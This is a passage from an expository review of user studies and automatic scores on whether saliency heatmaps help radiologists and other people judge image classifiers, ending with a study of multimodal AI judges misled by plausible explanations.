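Saporta and colleagues point out that either the classifier or the attribution method could cause a poorly placed map. The difference matters to an engineer fixing the system, but a radiologist who uses the map to find a lesion will look in the wrong place either way. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM localized better when the classifier was more confident. A hospital could therefore try showing maps only for confident predictions, but many difficult cases would then have no map.

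### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested computed maps on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI's suggestions were correct for 70% of the images.

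Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions, in random order. The suggestion appeared alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a short text explanation, or with both. Participants believed they were working with four different AIs, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. Its last feature maps had only 7 × 7 cells, so the Grad-CAM maps were coarse.

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants spent longer on images with a map (39.6 seconds) than on images without an explanation (36.0 seconds), whereas the boxes on chocolate had made people faster. On average, participants ranked the AI with maps last of the four, slightly behind the AI without explanations.

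The average combines effects in opposite directions. Three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. This rating is about the patient, not the classifier, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then used the ratings to divide the explanations into a better and a worse half, and compared them with the correctness of the advice.

| | Advice incorrect | Advice correct |
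|---|---|---|
| Worse explanation | can reveal the error | can cast doubt on good advice |
| Better explanation | can make the error convincing | can support good advice |

When the quality of the map did not match the correctness of the advice, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. These mismatches included poor maps for correct advice, which resemble the misplaced boxes on chocolate, and good maps for incorrect advice. A good map for incorrect advice presumably marks a real abnormality that the AI has misidentified, and a doctor who sees something wrong in the marked place may accept the AI's diagnosis.

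When quality and correctness matched, map and text together did best, 4.5 points ahead of the map alone. With incorrect advice, participants who read only a text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map, although they had ranked the AI with text explanations first. A heatmap's vagueness may help here because it gives the reader less of an argument to agree with.

Earlier reader studies have had mixed results on whether maps help on their own. Kayser and colleagues cite one in which visual explanations improved diagnoses by physicians who were not radiologists, and another in which maps did not improve the detection of lung nodules.

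### Heatmaps before a verdict

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), heatmaps made detection worse. 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each looked at three examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder region, drawn at random from a set of 21, and decided whether there was any pathology. They answered first without help, then after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally after seeing the AI's prediction and its confidence.

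In the nine examinations that showed pathology, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict. These averages give students and qualified radiographers equal weight. Pooling all the answers gives a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%. Most of the fall came from students, whose accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.7%. Students also changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers did.

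The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its errors don't fully explain the result, because the heatmaps didn't help on those 12 either. Accuracy on them was 49.2% both before and after people saw the heatmap, and 62.6% after they saw the AI's verdict.

One likely reason is that participants saw each heatmap before they knew the AI's verdict. Heat on the wrist could mean that the AI had detected a fracture there, or that it had used that region to classify the bone as normal. In the chocolate experiments, a box always meant a suspected fault. If the heat lay on an intact part of the bone, participants may also have concluded that there was no fracture anywhere, as people did with misplaced boxes. Rainey and colleagues did not compare the heatmaps with the positions of the fractures, so this is a guess.

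The rise after the verdict is also hard to interpret, because participants gave their first two answers for each image separately but judged the verdict for the whole examination after seeing all its images again. A fracture may be visible from the side but not from the front, so an examination is easier to judge than one of its images. Many participants worked on ordinary devices, 43% of them on mobile phones, which may explain why accuracy was low throughout.

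### From 96.7% to 99.9%

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without a heatmap and then with a Grad-CAM heatmap. With the heatmap, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%.

For one radiologist reading 912 images, this means about one error instead of about 30. But the reading with heatmaps always came second. A radiologist who looks at an image again may notice what she missed, and she will usually be quicker because she knows the image. Part of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could have occurred without heatmaps. The chocolate experiments avoided this problem by varying the order of the blocks and by never comparing two answers from the same person to the same trial.

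The heatmap may also have revealed the classifier's answer. If maps of cancerous and healthy slices look different, a radiologist can learn to infer that answer from the map. In its final test, the classifier that Nady and colleagues trained was right on over 99% of a set of the same size, so anyone who followed it would have scored about as well as the radiologists did with the maps.

The 912 images are also not independent cases. The test set of that size contained 38 slices from each of 24 patients. If the radiologists read the same set, recognising a tumour in one slice would have helped them with neighbouring slices.

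The maps were apparently good cues. Their average IoU with the lesions radiologists outlined was 0.72, and their hottest point lay on the lesion in 91% of cases. They quite possibly helped, but the design can't show how much, and it would have produced some improvement even with useless maps.

The experiment in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) included a way to check for this. Three radiologists judged 160 chest X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, where air sits between the lung and the chest wall. They too answered first without a map and then with one. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method based on a transformer's attention, but 10 images had an artificial map drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax, and another 10 had a random map.

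Random maps give the reader a second look but no information, so any improvement with them must come from the second look or from chance. The artificial maps indicate how much a reader could gain from a cue in exactly the right place. With three readers and ten images, there are only 30 answers for each kind of map, so a difference of less than about 20 percentage points between the two kinds could easily be chance.

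### Finding the place and making the diagnosis

None of these medical experiments scored readers on where they thought the abnormality was. They scored whether readers gave the right diagnosis or correctly judged that something was present. A reader has to look at the lesion and then also recognise it, so the chance of a correct report is roughly

$$P(\text{report})\approx P(\text{look})\times P(\text{recognise}\mid\text{look})$$

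If radiologists look at a certain kind of lesion in 70% of scans and recognise it in 60% of those, they will report it in 42% of scans. A perfect highlight makes them look every time, which raises the figure to 60%. To raise it further, the highlight would also have to change how they judge what they see.

People inspecting chocolate missed faults mainly because they didn't look at them. In the second experiment, people without boxes looked at the fault in 73.5% of the correct-detection trials and reported it in 67.3%, so they recognised most of the faults they looked at. Chest X-rays are different because a doctor may see a shadow immediately and still be unsure whether it is pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, and marking the shadow doesn't resolve that. This may be why the maps in Kayser and colleagues' experiment made so little difference on average, although another possible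 reason is that the maps were coarse.

The results for single X-rays in the experiment with 220 physicians loosely fit this explanation. When the advice was correct, the boxes made the largest difference for a rib fracture, which physicians diagnosed correctly in 64% of readings with boxes and 46% with a similar case. A broken rib is easy to overlook among two dozen others, and a typical X-ray of another patient's fracture doesn't show where to look. For one of the two collapsed lungs, accuracy was 97% with either explanation. These comparisons were picked afterwards from eight cases, so some of the difference is probably chance.

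A radiologist can also give the correct diagnosis but be wrong about the location. For example, a scan might show an old scar in the left lung and a small tumour in the right. If a heatmap marks the scar, the radiologist may mistake it for a tumour and answer "cancer". Researchers who score only the diagnosis would count her answer as correct, although she has overlooked the tumour and might send the patient for a biopsy of the wrong lung. To detect this error, they would have to ask her to mark the lesion and compare her mark with the tumour's location.

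## Do automatic scores predict which heatmaps help people?

A program can compute pointing-game or deletion scores for thousands of heatmaps overnight. A user study needs participants, instructions and a suitable task, so researchers often skip it. Kim, Meister and colleagues report in *HIVE* that designing a study, which takes time and expertise, is harder than paying for one. One of their studies cost $70 for 50 participants.

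Researchers who rely on scores alone assume that a map with a better score is more useful. This could be true across images, with people doing better on photographs whose maps score well, or across methods, with people doing better with the attribution method that has the better average score. A developer choosing between Grad-CAM and LIME needs the scores to predict which method helps people more, even if they don't predict how well people do on single photographs.

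### Localization scores and people's decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 saw ImageNet photographs and the rest saw photographs of dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible.

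For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers correlated people's accuracy with three localization scores for the heatmap they saw: the pointing game, the IoU with an annotated box, and whether that IoU exceeded 0.5. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The largest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. People often answered correctly when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

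These correlations probably understate the true relationship. Each map had only about two viewers, so the accuracy for a single map was often 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between photographs. With two viewers per map, chance would then account for 60% of the variation in measured accuracy, and a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.22. The researchers had also dropped three methods after a pilot study because their maps looked too noisy to be useful. Leaving out the worst maps narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken correlations.

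The comparison also doesn't test whether localization scores predict how well people catch errors, because the classifier was right about every photograph in it. When a photograph is misclassified, the annotated box marks the true class, while the heatmap explains a different class.

Averages for whole methods are no more encouraging. The next table shows people's accuracy on a test set in which the classifier labeled one third of the images correctly. The rest were ordinary images it misclassified and adversarial images, photographs with tiny changes computed to make a classifier fail.

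| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The outlines came from a program that doesn't use the classifier. They would probably score well in the pointing game, but on ImageNet people did about as well with them as with real attribution maps. On dog images, people with Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people with no explanation.

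Kim and colleagues also compared maps' localization scores with people's confidence in the model's predictions. They hid the class names so that participants had to use the maps and could not check the label against the picture. In one task, 50 people saw Grad-CAM maps for single predictions about bird photographs and judged whether each prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. People's confidence had almost no correlation with the localization scores, which were the pointing game, its energy version and IoU.

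Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias caused by explanations. The experiment can't establish this, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation. People who assume that classifiers are usually right would give similar answers.

In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and picked the one they thought was correct. For bird photographs, they were correct 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. Their choices had no meaningful relationship with localization either. Telling participants the true class of ImageNet photographs lowered their accuracy slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% when the classifier was right. The researchers suggest that people who know the class may favour maps that mark the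 object neatly, even if this is a poor guide to the correct prediction. But with 50 people per group, a two-point drop could easily be due to chance.

### Faithfulness scores and learning to predict a classifier

Localization scores compare a map with the object region, so they may be the wrong scores for tasks about a classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested a faithfulness score instead in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening. Participants studied examples of a classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new photographs shown without heatmaps. Each of the three rounds had five new examples and seven test questions.

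The researchers defined the usefulness of a method after $K$ examples as

$$U_K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying } K \text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying } K \text{ examples without maps})}$$

and combined the three rounds into one number. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Removing the maps before the test matters, because a map that somehow encoded the classifier's answer would otherwise look very useful without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

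There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier told wolves and huskies apart by the background, as in the earlier study with snow. In the second, it told two plant families apart by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would make this mistake.

| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
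|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the wolves and the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM was far ahead on wolves, where the cue was a large area of background. The plain input gradient was among the worst methods on wolves but among the best on leaves, where the relevant features may have been fine details such as veins and margins. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no map on both wolves and leaves.

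Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion test. They found no pattern that could explain why the maps failed to help people on the fox task. On the other two tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. They conclude that deletion scores predict usefulness poorly, and suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful.

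The evidence for that last suggestion is weak. Each task provides only six data points, one for each method, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero. The data are therefore evidence against a very close relationship between deletion scores and usefulness, but they don't rule out a moderate one in either direction. The deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

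A different score better predicted how much the maps helped people. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a program whose similarity scores approximate human judgements. The more similar they looked, the less the maps helped. The highlighted regions of kit foxes and red foxes looked very similar with all six methods. If a map marks the ears of both animals, a participant learns where the classifier found its evidence but not which ear shape leads to which answer. This explanation fits the fox results well, but the correlation probably depends heavily on differences between the three tasks, which also used different classifiers and required different knowledge.

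### Ratings, performance and seven automatic scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared people's opinions, their performance and seven automatic scores in one experiment. The analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that passes only positive values back through the network, and it mostly marks edges.

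For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust. The table includes three of the automatic scores.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
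| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Energy inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. But guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion and energy, so a developer choosing by most of the scores would have picked the wrong method for this task. Users' ratings showed no significant differences, so a developer could not have learned from them that Grad-CAM helped more.

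Choosing the wrong method would have made little difference, since the groups differed by only about two or three points on either measure of performance. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also have come from how the maps were displayed. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none behind the map. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but those with Grad-CAM did not have to match the two by eye. The experiment had no group without maps, so it is unclear whether even Grad-CAM helped.

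Kares and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps scored better. For each 0.1 increase in the share of energy inside the object's box, estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the truth with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer with guided backpropagation. Better deletion scores also went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. But results were inconsistent across the 21 tests, which covered seven scores for each of three methods. Twelve tests were significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction.

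These tests probably overstate how much is known. The scores had only 12 values per method, one per class, although roughly 55 people gave an estimate for every class. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If the classifier is unexpectedly bad at recognising one class, nearly everyone will overestimate how well it does on that class, and any score that happens to be high there will seem to mislead people.

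The researchers may also have read one of the scores backwards. Two of the seven scores measure how concise a map is, but they rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. If one of these two, sparseness, should be reversed, the count becomes seven results in the expected direction and five in the opposite one. Either way, it would be risky to use these scores instead of participants.

### People and a network classify the same fragments

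Automatic scores and people agreed better in an experiment that gave both the same task. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. For some copies, they selected that 5% with an attribution method, either Grad-CAM or XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients within segments of the picture. For other copies, they used the places that earlier participants had looked at, or the regions they had drawn, when classifying the photograph.

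In the second and stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a class name and then a fragment, and decided whether they matched. Wrong names always came from a similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network being explained and recorded how often its top five answers included the correct class. This is close to a single step of an insertion test, because it measures how well the network recognises an image from its hottest pixels alone. The table omits the network's success rates for indoor scenes because they were all zero.

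| Who chose the fragment | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor scenes | People's errors: landscapes | Network's successes: objects | Network's successes: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, by gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 5% |
| People, by drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% |

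The researchers conclude that the results for people and the network largely agreed on the two attribution methods. Both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. That conclusion seems to overstate the agreement somewhat. With 20 photographs of each kind, the network had three successes on landscapes with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. On indoor scenes, it recognised nothing until the researchers enlarged the fragments, and then it did best with XRAI, the method with which people had made the most errors at 5%.

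People and the network performed differently with the fragments that humans had chosen. People made about as few errors on objects with gaze fragments as with drawn ones, but the network's success rate was 35% with gaze fragments and 80% with drawn ones. The gaze fragments often consisted of scattered blobs, which Müller and colleagues suspect people can ignore and the network can't. If so, a map can score worse on an automatic test because of its shape, even when its content is just as informative to a person.

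Ratings were a good guide to performance in this case. Thirty-two participants from the two experiments rated how well each fragment depicted its class, on a scale from 1 to 10. XRAI averaged 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7 for objects, compared with 4.5 and 7.2 for indoor scenes. Asking how well a fragment shows a lighthouse, for example, is much closer to what people had to do with it than asking about general satisfaction and trust after the whole task, as Kares and colleagues did.

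The experiment measured how informative the marked areas are, but it did not test whether the maps help people. Comparing them with the full photograph would have been pointless, because people classify an object such as a lighthouse more easily when they can see all of it.

### Benefits, null effects and costs in 47 studies

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review by Romy Müller (preprint 2024, published 2025), covers 68 user studies from 52 publications. According to the preprint, 47 of the studies compared people who had heatmaps with people who had no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% found some null effect and 29.8% found some harm.

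The percentages add up to 155% because one study can count in all three groups. For example, a study might find that maps help people notice a classifier's errors, make no difference when the classifier is right, and slow everyone down. Of the 47 studies, 26 found a benefit, 33 found a null effect and 14 found a negative effect. Since 26 and 33 add up to 59, at least 12 studies must have found both a benefit and a null effect.

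The figures also don't show how large the effects were. A study that found a large benefit overall and a small harm in one condition counts once under each heading. A study of ten people counts as much as one of several hundred, and a small study may have found no effect only because it had too few participants to detect a benefit. The review deliberately set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics, and only about half of its 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance. The figures therefore don't mean that a new heatmap has a 55% chance of being useful.

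The review's comparison of tasks is more informative. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or a bug in a classifier. They never helped people understand why a classifier confuses two similar classes, as with the foxes. Participants had to predict the classifier's answer in all three of Colin and colleagues' tasks, so the wording of a task is a poor guide to whether maps will help. It matters more whether the missing information is a location.

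The review found less benefit when people had to classify the image themselves. In one study it covers, maps didn't improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces. People probably know where wrinkles are, but not how to convert them into an age. But learners who saw maps as feedback while practising on very similar classes were more accurate in a later test.

Whether heatmaps help also depends on whether the classifier is right. They helped people judge the classifier mostly when its answer was wrong, since a strange highlight can reveal a mistake. For people who had to classify the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right. A map for a wrong answer can draw attention to the wrong feature or make the answer more convincing.

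A short calculation shows how much the mix of images can affect a result. Suppose people decide whether to accept a classifier's answers, and a heatmap raises their acceptance rate by $\delta$ for right and wrong answers alike. If the classifier is right in a share $A$ of cases, people's accuracy changes by

$$A\,\delta-(1-A)\,\delta=(2A-1)\,\delta$$

With $\delta=0.1$, accuracy rises by 6 points when the classifier is right 80% of the time and falls by about 3 points when it is right one third of the time. The maps are the same in both cases, so no score computed from the maps could predict whether they help or harm.

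This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues report two different results for ImageNet. On their test set, where the classifier labeled about a third of the images correctly, heatmaps barely changed accuracy. When they left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how common they are in practice, accuracy was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. They also note that people shown explanations tended to accept the classifier's labels more often, except those shown outlines of conspicuous objects.

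### Do scores and user studies test different things?

Developers of automatic scores can reply that none of this discredits the scores, because a deletion test evaluates the explanation, while a user study also evaluates the display, the instructions, the task and the person. A faithful map can fail to help because people misread it or because they need to know something other than a location. Kares and colleagues take a similar view and recommend using both automatic scores, to check technical soundness, and user studies, to measure whether people benefit.

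The reply is largely right about faithfulness. If a method marks the true evidence in 90% of images, but people read its maps correctly only half the time, it leads them to the evidence in 45% of images. The method in the earlier example was less faithful but easier to read, and it led them there in 54%. It is therefore more useful, even though a faithfulness score would be correct to rank it lower. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM may be a real example, since guided backpropagation's thin edges, shown without the photograph, are probably harder to read than Grad-CAM's coloured areas on top of it.

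But if a deletion score measures only the explanation, a better score is no evidence that doctors or developers will do better with the new method, and the scores were attractive because they seemed to provide that evidence. The reply also depends on the scores measuring faithfulness well. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, insertion and deletion scores favored different methods, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness, so some of the divergence from human performance may come from the scores themselves.

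Localization scores should predict how useful a heatmap is when people are searching for the object itself. Nguyen et al. and Kim et al. instead asked people to judge a classifier's answers, mostly on photographs where the object was easy to see. The chocolate experiments suggest that location matters greatly in a real search, but their boxes did not come from an attribution method. A direct test would give people attribution maps with a wide range of localization scores and ask them to find small, inconspicuous targets.

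### AI models in place of participants

AI models that accept both images and text could be a compromise between automatic scores and user studies. A researcher could show such a model the photograph, the classifier's answer and the explanation, and ask whether the answer is right. Companies and researchers already use these models as judges when they train and evaluate other AI systems.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 multimodal judges. The judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke mistakes. The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation, which was text, not a heatmap.

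| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges about as much as arguments written to persuade. The judges also accepted more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and looking only at that figure would hide the problem.

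To find out whether the explanations had impaired the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. If a judge accepts a share $H$ of correct answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater readiness to accept. On average, plausible explanations lowered $c$ by about 0.4 and left $d'$ without a clear change. So the judges became more lenient, but no worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

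An extra test, on another set of questions, added a visual highlight that was closer to a heatmap. The researchers drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, even when that answer was wrong. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a written justification, and 50.3% when they saw both the justification and the box. Highlighting a plausible object therefore seems to make people even less likely to reject a wrong answer than the text alone does, although the experiment did not test the box alone.

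The effect of explanations varied between models. On the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but explanations misled Luna on the other set. Instructing judges to decide conservatively helped on average, though some models improved a lot and others not at all. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but anyone using one as a judge would have to test it.

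To predict which heatmaps help people, an AI judge would have to be misled by the same maps as they are, and to a similar degree. Cai and colleagues did not compare their judges with human participants in this way. With an ordinary justification, the AI judges accepted about 70% of the wrong answers, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps of birds accepted 67% of the wrong predictions, but the tasks were so different that the similarity is probably a coincidence. Without a direct comparison, a researcher who replaces participants with an AI judge may end up favouring the attribution method with the most plausible maps, whether or not people make better decisions with them.
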